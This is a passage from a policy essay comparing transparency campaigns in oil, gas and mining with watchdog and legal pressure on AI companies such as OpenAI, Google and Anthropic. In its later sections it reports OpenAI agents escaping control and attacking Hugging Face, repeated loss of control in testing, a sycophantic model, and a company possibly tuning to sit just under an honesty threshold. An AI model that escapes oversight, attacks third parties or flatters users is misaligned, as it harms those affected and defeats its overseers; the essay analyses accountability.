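These counts need care because they give a small case study the same weight as a large statistical comparison. Studies that the EITI commissioned reported success 73% of the time, compared with 52% for peer-reviewed studies. It is also harsh to judge a scheme with an international budget of about $5 million a year by whether it reduced national poverty.

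The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and collects studies of development programmes, applied a much stricter test in *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sectors* (Rathinam, Finetti and colleagues, 2019). From 3,821 records, it kept only studies that could credibly separate a scheme's effect from everything else going on at the time, and systematic reviews of such studies. Twenty qualified, of which eighteen evaluated particular schemes, including nine about the EITI.

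The other two were reviews of earlier research, and 3ie had low confidence in both because of major weaknesses in their methods. One was the review of 45 studies behind the table above. *The Effectiveness and Impact of Public Governance Oriented Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Brockmyer and Fox, 2015) covered 79 studies. No qualifying study examined financial audits by third parties, the Kimberley Process or the Publish What You Pay campaign. After nearly two decades and a great deal of donor money, there was little rigorous research on whether these schemes worked.

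#### The dispute about corruption

The main difficulty is that countries choose whether to join the EITI. If corruption falls in member countries, the EITI may have caused the fall, or reforming governments may have been more likely to join. A comparison with non-members only helps if they are similar to the members.

A prominent study by Sovacool and colleagues compared changes between 2002 and 2014 in a World Bank index of perceived corruption. Countries that joined the EITI during that period did not improve significantly more than those that did not. Fenton Villar raises two objections. The World Bank recalculates its scale every year, so a country's scores in 2002 and 2014 are not strictly comparable. The study also counted countries that had only just joined, which would hide any effect that took time to appear.

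Fenton Villar instead used the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines 17 international surveys and keeps its scale constant over time. The analysis covered 78 developing countries from 2002 to 2016, 33 of which had publicly committed to the EITI. In a simple comparison, members improved by 0.025 standard deviations more than non-members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But in 2002 the future members already differed sharply from the other countries in income, aid and perceived corruption. Fenton Villar therefore gave more weight to the non-members that resembled the members, until the two groups had almost identical averages on these and several other characteristics. Members improved by 0.347 standard deviations more than this adjusted group, and the 21 fully compliant countries by 0.391 more. About 64% of members scored better than the average comparison country,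 compared with the half or so that would have if the EITI had made no difference.

The result depends on the adjustment, so Fenton Villar checked whether it was justified by running the same analysis on the years from 1997 to 2002, before the EITI existed. The unadjusted groups were already moving apart in those years but the adjusted groups were not, which means the simple comparison was misleading. An unmeasured factor would have had to more than double a country's likelihood of joining to overturn the main finding.

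This is probably the best evidence in the EITI's favour, but it is based on what people think about corruption across the whole public sector. If business people rate a country as cleaner because it joined a well-known transparency scheme, its score will improve even if bribery hasn't fallen. Officials in Zambia wanted to join partly to correct what they saw as misconceptions about corruption. Fenton Villar's analysis mostly found effects in the same direction on other corruption indices, but some of these could have been due to chance.

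Studies of single countries disagree too. They often compare a member with an artificial country built from a weighted mixture of real non-members. Fenton Villar and Papyrakis (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) on corruption in Zambia*, used this method and found that perceptions of corruption improved after Zambia committed to the scheme. When López-Cazar, Papyrakis and Pellegrini applied it to five countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, only Trinidad and Tobago improved, and only marginally. Peru was among the four that did not improve, but another study, based on evidence from firms, reported that corruption fell significantly there after it joined, though not in Mali. The study suggests this may be because Peru had an active civil society and a government that genuinely wanted the scheme to work.

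#### What the people involved reported

The EITI later commissioned an evaluation that relied less on indices. Voconiq and Square Circle's *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022) drew on case studies of ten countries, interviews, a survey of people involved in the scheme and surveys of citizens in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria. It credits the EITI with making data available that would not otherwise exist in many countries and with bringing officials, companies and campaigners together.

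Its findings on conduct were much weaker. The evaluators found less evidence that the EITI influenced how companies operated, and heard concerns that many companies treated it as a form to fill in. They found few cases in which EITI reports had explicitly revealed corruption, although many of the people consulted thought the scheme had made corruption less acceptable. They may be right, but most of them worked with the EITI and had reason to think well of it.

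When asked what mattered to them, citizens ranked safety, local jobs and environmental damage well ahead of financial transparency. AI watchdogs could also make the mistake of publishing information that the public cares little about. A precise account of which risk category a company forgot to rate may be very important to a specialist, but it may matter little to a parent who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for their child.

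### When the law requires disclosure

Campaigners kept pushing for legislation. The United States was the first to pass a law, but it took fourteen years to produce a report. Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make extractive companies listed on US exchanges disclose what they paid to governments. The SEC adopted a rule in August 2012. The SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* records that the oil industry sued and a federal court struck the rule down the following year. The SEC adopted a second version in 2016. In February 2017 a new Congress overturned it, and President Trump signed the repeal.

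But Section 1504 remained law after Congress repealed the rule, so the SEC had to write another. It adopted the third version in December 2020, and most companies had until September 2024 to file their first reports, according to Covington's *First Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due by September 26, 2024* (2024). EarthRights, a legal advocacy group, noted that Exxon, Chevron and ConocoPhillips were among the companies that published figures for the first time.

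The requirement has remained in place since then. Tucker and Holmes (2025) told companies to file again by 29 September 2025 in *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers*. A copy of the SEC's *Form SD, specialized disclosure report*, checked in February 2026, still included the requirement, and Mayer Brown's *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines and Financial Statement Staleness Dates* (2025) listed the next deadline as 28 September 2026.

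Other governments moved faster. The European Union passed its law in 2013 and Canada in 2014, and their companies began reporting between 2014 and 2017. Countries considering these laws faced a problem like BP's in Angola. *Stag Hunt Anti-Corruption Disclosures Concerning Natural Resources* compares the long American process to a "stag hunt" from game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to give up does better to hunt a hare alone. Likewise, a country may accept strict rules for the companies on its stock exchange if it expects other countries to do the same, and hesitate if it thinks only its own companies will be affected. By 2016 the SEC was ready to accept reports prepared under European or Canadian law, as Torys' *New "Publish What You Pay" Rules Adopted by SEC for Resource Extraction Sector* (2016) explains, so a company could satisfy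 several governments with one report.

#### What the European and Canadian laws did

These laws gave researchers a better test than the EITI had because they took effect in different years in different countries. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad* (Rauter, 2020) compared European and Canadian companies, which had to publish their payments, with competitors that did not. With the start dates spread out, a single event such as a fall in the oil price could not easily explain a difference between the two groups.

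Rauter took the payment figures from reports by the EITI, a voluntary scheme, in which host countries listed payments from both before and after the mandatory disclosure laws took effect. Without these reports, there might have been no way to measure what the laws achieved.

After disclosure became compulsory, the companies that had to report paid host governments about 12% more. The increase was larger among companies that NGOs had targeted in shaming campaigns or that received heavy media coverage. It was also larger in more corrupt countries, and among companies whose payments depended heavily on local officials' discretion, which makes those payments vulnerable to bribery. Rauter concludes that, because of the reports, a company's reputation suffered more if it appeared to be exploiting a poor country.

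This is the strongest support in the oil, gas and mining record for the theory behind the Midas Project and the AI Safety Index, and unlike much of the EITI research, it concerns companies directly. The laws required companies only to publish what they paid, not to pay more. Companies seem to have changed their conduct because they expected someone to read the figures, and those with the most reason to fear campaigners changed the most. Global Witness contributed by writing a handbook on spotting suspiciously low payments and training journalists and activists to use it.

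But the companies that had to disclose also cut their new investments by 28% relative to companies that did not have to. In African licence auctions, they submitted fewer bids and won fewer licences. Competitors that could keep their payments secret invested more. When licences passed to these competitors, average output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points compared with licences that went to disclosing companies. Rauter blames the uneven coverage of the rules, not disclosure itself. Large European firms seem to have agreed. The French oil company Total wrote to the SEC in 2020 in support of equivalent American rules, saying they would "restore a level playing field".

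An AI disclosure law that covered only some developers could have the same effect. If disclosure made those developers more cautious, customers might move to one the law did not cover, and the public could end up using models that nobody had examined.

The extra 12% shows that companies paid governments more, but not what those governments did with the money. Corrupt officials might have stolen some of it.

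#### Comparing the law with the voluntary scheme

The United States tried both approaches and abandoned both in 2017. It had agreed to implement the EITI in its own large oil and mining industries. In November the Trump administration withdrew, saying that the scheme did not fit US law but that the country would still support the EITI abroad. The withdrawal did not require a court ruling or a vote in Congress, and the United States has not implemented the standard since. Congress had overturned the disclosure rule in February, but the rule later came back because the law requiring it was still in force.

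A law is harder to leave than a voluntary scheme, as Gyges and others argue about oversight of AI companies, but it is much easier for the industry to delay. American campaigners had no disclosures under section 1504 to read between 2010 and 2024.

The two approaches may help or hinder each other. Lujala and colleagues think the EITI made transparency respectable, which helped the American, European and Canadian laws gain acceptance. Their longer article also reports the opposite suspicion, that the EITI delayed those laws by absorbing campaigners' attention and softening their demands. Opponents of legislation could argue that a constructive voluntary scheme was already dealing with the problem, as oil executives did to one of the researchers in 2011. Gyges fears that AI companies will use their embedded evaluators in the same way.

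Both effects could be real. The voluntary scheme did not prevent laws from passing in Europe and Canada within about a decade, but nobody can say whether they would have passed sooner without it.

### Who has to know, and who has to act

Most studies examine whether publishing information helped, but not who received it. *Using information to break the political resource curse in natural gas management in Mozambique* (Armand, Costa and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that tested this directly in Cabo Delgado, a poor northern province where an enormous natural gas field had recently been discovered offshore. Many people there had not heard of the discovery, especially women, younger people and those with lower incomes.

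The researchers divided 206 communities at random into groups:

- In some communities, only the local leader received information about the discovery, the plans for extraction and the revenue and jobs it might bring.
- In others, citizens received the same information as the leader.
- In a further set, citizens also formed small committees of about ten people and discussed how the community should spend the money.
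- The remaining communities received nothing, which gave the researchers a baseline for comparison.

The researchers looked at what people did as well as what they said. They gave leaders zinc roofing sheets and money for community meetings, and tracked what happened to both. They also asked leaders to choose people for a community taskforce. Finally, they invited citizens to bid for a meeting with a district administrator, which indicated how much people would pay for access to power.

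When only leaders had the information, they became more accepting of corruption, misused more of the resources meant for the community and relied less on merit in choosing the taskforce. Citizens in those places also put more effort into winning favours from powerful people. Where citizens had the information too, they became more active in community affairs, trusted the government more and demanded more of it. The committees produced the largest effects on community activity. Armand, Coutts and colleagues later used data on the location of conflicts and found less violence where citizens had been informed and involved (*Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, 2020).

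The experiment counts against the idea that any disclosure is better than none. An evaluator who tells only a company and a few officials about a danger gives them an advantage over everyone else, and they may not use it in the public interest. But the experiment does not show what happens when a campaigner exposes misconduct, because the information was about future wealth. The effects are also short-term, and village chiefs have little in common with the heads of AI companies.

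The political scientist Jonathan Fox offers a broader explanation for results like these in *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?* (2015). Fox argues that researchers have been testing two different approaches under the same name. Projects that Fox calls "tactical" give people information about poor public services in the hope that they will complain loudly enough to get a response. The evidence for these is mixed at best. "Strategic" projects help people organise, protect them from reprisals, and strengthen the parts of government that can investigate and punish. These have a more promising record.

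Fox summarises the second approach as "voice" plus "teeth". People who learn that an official has stolen money often do nothing, because complaining alone is risky and unlikely to work. If many people complain together, the official will find it harder to ignore them. But a determined official can still wait until they give up, unless a prosecutor, auditor or minister is willing to act. Reformers inside government, in turn, are often too weak to act without public pressure.

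This would explain why the EITI succeeded in producing reports but did little to reduce corruption. It gave some campaigners a seat on a committee, but it did not organise the wider public and could not make prosecutors act on gaps in the accounts.

Rauter's results are harder to fit into Fox's argument. No government had threatened to punish European and Canadian companies for paying too little, yet they paid more. Fox was mainly writing about public officials, who may not care what foreign newspapers say about them. A large company that needs to keep its customers, staff and shareholders has more to lose from a bad reputation, and the campaigners who threatened these companies' reputations were already organised. State sanctions may therefore matter less for companies that depend on public goodwill. Governments still played an important part, because their disclosure rules forced every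 company covered to publish comparable figures.

### What finding would settle the point

No study has yet compared the explanations directly. A decisive study would follow the same kind of payment, under the same disclosure law, in places that differed in whether local groups used the figures and whether officials had the power and the will to act on them. If companies paid more everywhere, publication would be enough. If they paid more only where groups used the figures, watchdogs would deserve much of the credit. If they paid more only where officials could punish them, the advocates of binding law would be right.

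Researchers could do part of this with an experiment. They cannot randomly assign laws to countries, but they could randomly choose which published payments a campaign group investigates and publicises, then see whether the companies that made those payments change their behaviour more than the rest. In 2017, Lujala and colleagues called for randomised trials, and for measures of corruption in the extractive sector itself instead of a country's general reputation for corruption.

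SB 53 offers a possible test for AI. All frontier developers have some duties under it, but only the large ones must publish and follow a safety framework. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after January 2026. They would need a measure of conduct independent of the companies' own reports, as Rauter had. One option is repeated outside tests of how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. Even then, so few companies train frontier models that one unusual developer could change the result. For now, the evidence has to come from individual cases in which a watchdog criticised an AI company and the company then did or did not change its conduct.

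## What outside pressure has changed at AI companies

AI companies have sometimes changed course after watchdogs criticised them, but it is hard to say how often the watchdogs caused the change. A company may have already planned the change, or may have been reacting to a regulator, a competitor or an accident of its own. The best clues are usually the order of events and anything the company said about its plans before the criticism.

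### OpenAI's restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and technology from the original nonprofit into a for-profit business but left the nonprofit's board in charge. In December 2024 it proposed to end the board's control and let a new public benefit corporation run the business.

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) relied on California charity law, which requires a charity's assets to keep serving its charitable purpose and the attorney general to ensure that they do. The coalition argued that OpenAI had been breaking this rule for years. For example, when the nonprofit's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, people with a financial interest in the company overturned the decision and forced out board members. The coalition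 also argued that investors had first claim on so much of the profit that the nonprofit would receive nothing for years, and no more than 2% for the foreseeable future after that.

The petitioners had a precedent from the 1990s, when California's regulators insisted that nonprofit health organisations that became companies transfer the charity's full value to new, independent foundations. The coalition wanted the same for OpenAI and asked Bonta to halt the restructuring in the meantime. Two weeks later another coalition, Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. Both officials had a say because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware.

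On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It said it had made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general.

Companies rarely give their critics this much credit, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already involved before either coalition wrote to them. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, which the California Attorney General's Office released in October 2025, Bonta said the investigation had lasted a year and a half, which would mean it began about a year before the petition. Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in December 2024 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded and now competes with through his own company.

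OpenAI also needed a settlement quickly. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed in a separate case, half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. This gave the attorneys general a strong bargaining position. The coalitions did not create that position, but they probably strengthened it by supplying legal arguments and making a quiet approval embarrassing.

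California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI promised to staff its safety committee properly and to add a nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. The profit cap was removed, and the petitioners did not get the independent nonprofit they had asked for.

The new director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, in which a coalition graded the company's first year under the memorandum, says the timing looks like public relations after the Hugging Face incident. The memorandum required OpenAI to appoint someone, but the incident may well have affected whom it chose.

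The report card also counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team just before the incident. The campaign helped preserve a legal structure, but it is much less clear that the structure has made OpenAI more careful.

Some of the report card's most damaging evidence came from Musk's lawsuit. Documents disclosed for the trial, which no watchdog could have obtained by asking, revealed OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders held stakes. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings.

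### SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Civil society groups can also claim some credit for the law that the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking. A California State Assembly analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as Encode Justice (now Encode), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all of them advocacy groups. Besides publishing a safety framework and following it, a large frontier developer must:

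- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model;
- tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days;
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework;
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

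Gallagher compares the maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The state also has no routine way to discover violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project tried to provide such a tip.

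#### The clause in dispute

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that rating obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment in place before release. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and so did not need the safeguards. According to Nolan, OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report released with the model.

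Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the text did not look ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who both read safety policies closely, agreed. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could know the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies, and one of its earlier, weaker models had already topped public rankings for completing long tasks unaided.

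The critics have the better argument about procedure. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and explains the change. If OpenAI always meant the clause to cover only autonomous models, it could easily have corrected the wording before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Instead, it explained the clause in a document about that model. This does not show that the model was dangerous, a separate question that the complaint could not settle.

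#### What the attorney general did next

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it was still building its capacity to oversee AI. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that month that Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme while also investigating xAI over sexualised images of real people.

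Enforcement sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and at the end of the month his office reported that it was subpoenaing documents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quoted him as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

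California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about how well it controlled them. An attack involving hundreds of agents lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI also admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

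Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI responded by saying the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The Midas Project can claim little credit for this. The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53, and the most striking evidence came from the incident and OpenAI's own admissions. There is some overlap, since the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and a prosecutor who has already read one carefully argued complaint on that theme may find the next easier to believe. But the attorney general has not announced any penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

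The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is more closely related to the incident. It concerned missing risk ratings for three later releases. OpenAI had promised to rate four categories of risk, including loss of control, but Forlini notes that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did apply to those models, has no such category. The complaint therefore identified a gap in OpenAI's documentation of the same kind of danger, but the Midas Project published it two months after the agents escaped.

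### Google's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report publicly on significant new models, and it had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Journalists soon noticed, and in early April a Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

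Google published a short model card in mid-April, which critics found thin, and a fuller version by the end of the month. It had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available, which didn't happen until June, so the card came out about two months early. Because Google had stated this plan beforehand, the early release is fairly good evidence that the criticism worked. But Google had also opened the model to more users in April, which made it harder to keep calling the model an experiment.

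The organised campaign came later and achieved less. PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office at the end of June. In August, months after the card was published, 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. PauseAI wanted Google to define when a model counts as deployed and to name the outside bodies that test it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

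A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety checks. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, so the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

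The criticism in 2025 therefore brought forward one document. It did not settle when Google has to publish the next one.

### Grades and scores

Scorecards put repeated pressure on many companies at once. The Future of Life Institute gathers evidence for its AI Safety Index from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then grades each company. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing.

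Most of the questions are multiple choice, and some offer answers that range from weaker to stronger policies, so anyone filling in the form can see what a better policy would look like. For instance, a company can say that it sets no deadline for dealing with a whistleblower's report, that it acknowledges reports within seven days, or that it also promises a final outcome within 90 days and lets the whistleblower go to a regulator if it misses the deadline. The institute publishes the answers and keeps the questions the same so that it can compare editions. But companies may skip questions, and their answers are self-reported.

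These are the overall grades of the six companies that appeared in all of the first three editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |

The July 2026 panel again ranked Anthropic first and again judged companies harshly on existential risks. No company had received better than a D in that area in either 2025 edition.

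Most of the grades rose during the first year, OpenAI's the most, but this doesn't show that the companies were responding to the index. The institute changed its indicators between editions, and Zhipu's fall to an F and recovery within twelve months suggests that a grade can change a lot without much change in a company's conduct. Governments were also introducing new legal duties. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also expected to have a safety framework.

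Whistleblowing policies show why these influences are hard to separate. In its 2025 survey response, Anthropic told the institute that it expected to share more about its whistleblowing policy soon. If it publishes a fuller policy, it might be doing so because the institute asked for one in its index, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers, or because other campaigners wanted it. It is hard to find public evidence that a company changed a safety practice mainly to improve its grade.

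Academics have also scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) broke each commitment into specific indicators and checked what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files anyone would need to copy a model, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

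A zero means that a company had published no evidence that it kept the promise. The company may have excellent security but withhold the details so that thieves can't use them. OpenAI scored 83% on the White House commitments and got a C in the AI Safety Index in the same summer, partly because the commitments were much less demanding than the index panel's standards. Neither exercise measured what companies would have done without being scored.

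### Lawsuits over harm to children

Lawsuits have produced faster and more visible changes than scorecards. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit, helped represent them. OpenAI announced plans for parental controls the day the suit was filed and introduced them about a month later. The controls let parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child could not use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

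OpenAI had probably already been working on the controls, since they would take more than a day to design. The lawsuit and its press coverage may explain why the controls arrived so soon.

*Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) describes a letter that the attorneys general of California and Delaware also sent to OpenAI's board that September. They raised the suicides and other harmful conversations between chatbots and children, and reminded the board that OpenAI's restructuring was subject to their review. OpenAI therefore had to reassure the two officials about child safety while asking them to approve a deal worth billions. Later that month, Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta, California's attorney general, had spoken to Altman and felt "encouraged" by the company's actions.

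Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, went further. It doesn't train frontier models on the scale of OpenAI, but it faced a similar case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, with help from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm. The company announced new protections for minors the same day. A judge allowed the case to go ahead in May 2025, and that October the company said it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The day before, two senators had proposed a law against AI companions for minors.

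The ban limited who could use the company's main product, so it was a much bigger concession than a new settings page. It came a year after Garcia sued, when the company faced lawsuits from several families and pressure from regulators and Congress, so no single one of them was solely responsible. But Garcia and her lawyers had put the danger on record before most officials took an interest, and the judge's decision created a real prospect of a trial.

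OpenAI's critics do not think parental controls solved the problem. In November 2025 the same two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market*). The suits alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Florida still alleged in its June 2026 complaint that children were becoming addicted to ChatGPT and that it collected their data without parental oversight.

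Ortutay and O'Brien also describe a campaign that involved no death or lawsuit. OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, let users make realistic clips of almost anybody. OpenAI tightened the rules after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, the actor Bryan Cranston and an actors' union. In a November 2025 letter, Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 altogether. Its policy advocate J.B. Branch said the changes were "all well and good if you're famous". OpenAI responded to estates and a union that had rights to defend and could make trouble for it in Hollywood, whereas Public Citizen was speaking for people who had no such power.

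### Pressure that failed at Anthropic

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Watchdogs recorded and criticised the change, but Anthropic went ahead with it.

Competition seems to have been the main reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind only itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training expect a return.

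Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the policy, as saying that the old policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous. If a finding of danger would force a company to stop work while its competitors continued, its staff have a strong motive not to find any. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but a watchdog that holds a company to a very demanding promise may get worse information as a result.

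The attorney general could not use SB 53 to enforce the pause commitment, because the commitment was never in the separate, thinner framework that Anthropic wrote for the law just before it took effect. Gallagher concludes that the commitment failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. This is consistent with Amodei's September essay, in which he asked all frontier developers to slow down together.

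The Center for AI Safety's statement in November 2026 also had no visible effect on Anthropic. It came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, which drew attention but left little time to influence investors. A company usually sets its share price and allocates the shares shortly before trading begins, so investors who read the statement would have had to reverse a decision they had practically made. The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures in a week, which may matter more to researchers deciding where to work, but any effect on Anthropic's recruitment would take months to appear.

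### When pressure works, and how to tell

Companies conceded most when critics could reach someone who controlled something the company needed. OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its restructuring. Character.AI faced families who could take it to a jury trial. The Midas Project had strong documentary evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex but could only hope that the attorney general would use it, and OpenAI conceded only that its wording was ambiguous.

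Companies also conceded more readily when they had less to give up. A model card takes some staff time and may embarrass the company, and parental controls may even reassure customers. Watchdogs have not yet made a frontier developer accept a long delay while its competitors continue. Character.AI's ban comes closest, and it took a year of litigation and political pressure.

Specific promises are easier to enforce, but a company may do only enough to meet the number. xAI released a coding model that far exceeded the company's limit of 50% on the MASK honesty test. Its next notable model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The limit may have started to influence xAI, or the company may have learned to aim just below it.

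Some of the biggest changes had little to do with watchdogs. Based on its own tests, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its top category. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because, after testing the model, it could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. No campaign had demanded these decisions, although both companies were following frameworks that outsiders had encouraged them to adopt.

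Within weeks, the Hugging Face incident brought about changes that campaigners had sought for years without success. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, with measures including shutdown controls and independent audits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fifteen states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and in October the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents. On 18 November, two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains and monitors its models and discloses incidents.

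Watchdogs may still have influenced what happened after the incident. Independent audits were a familiar idea by August 2026 because researchers and campaigners had spent years proposing them, and there was already a law to strengthen, SB 53, because advocacy groups had sponsored it. After an accident, officials and companies under pressure to act quickly tend to use existing proposals. Checking whether a company changed its conduct in the month after a complaint would miss this kind of influence.

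Better evidence is possible, most directly from internal documents that show why a company made a decision. Emails from April 2025 might reveal whether OpenAI's executives were worried about the coalitions, about Musk or only about the attorneys general. Lawsuits sometimes uncover such documents, and embedded evaluators could ask the staff involved.

Comparisons between companies would help too. If chatbot makers that nobody had sued introduced parental controls as quickly as OpenAI did, the Raine case probably made little difference, although a lawsuit against one company can also prompt others to act. Because the AI Safety Index uses the same questionnaire in each edition, researchers could also check whether companies improve more on the practices it asks about than on similar practices it leaves out.

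Watchdogs could also test their own influence. A group that found ten minor breaches of safety policies could report them all privately to the companies, then publicise five chosen at random and see which the companies fixed first. It could not reasonably do this with serious dangers, because it would have to keep quiet about problems that might hurt people.

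## What watchdogs are able to see

Companies often have no duty to publish their most revealing records. Campaigners in oil, gas and mining spent two decades winning more detailed disclosure but still relied on leaks and court cases for some of their biggest discoveries. AI watchdogs start from a weaker position because developers decide who may see their internal records and often what those people may publish.

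### From national totals to single projects

The national totals in early EITI reports were of little use to people living beside a mine. If the total from mining was $400 million, they could not tell whether their local mine had paid $5 million or $50 million, so they had no useful question to ask its managers.

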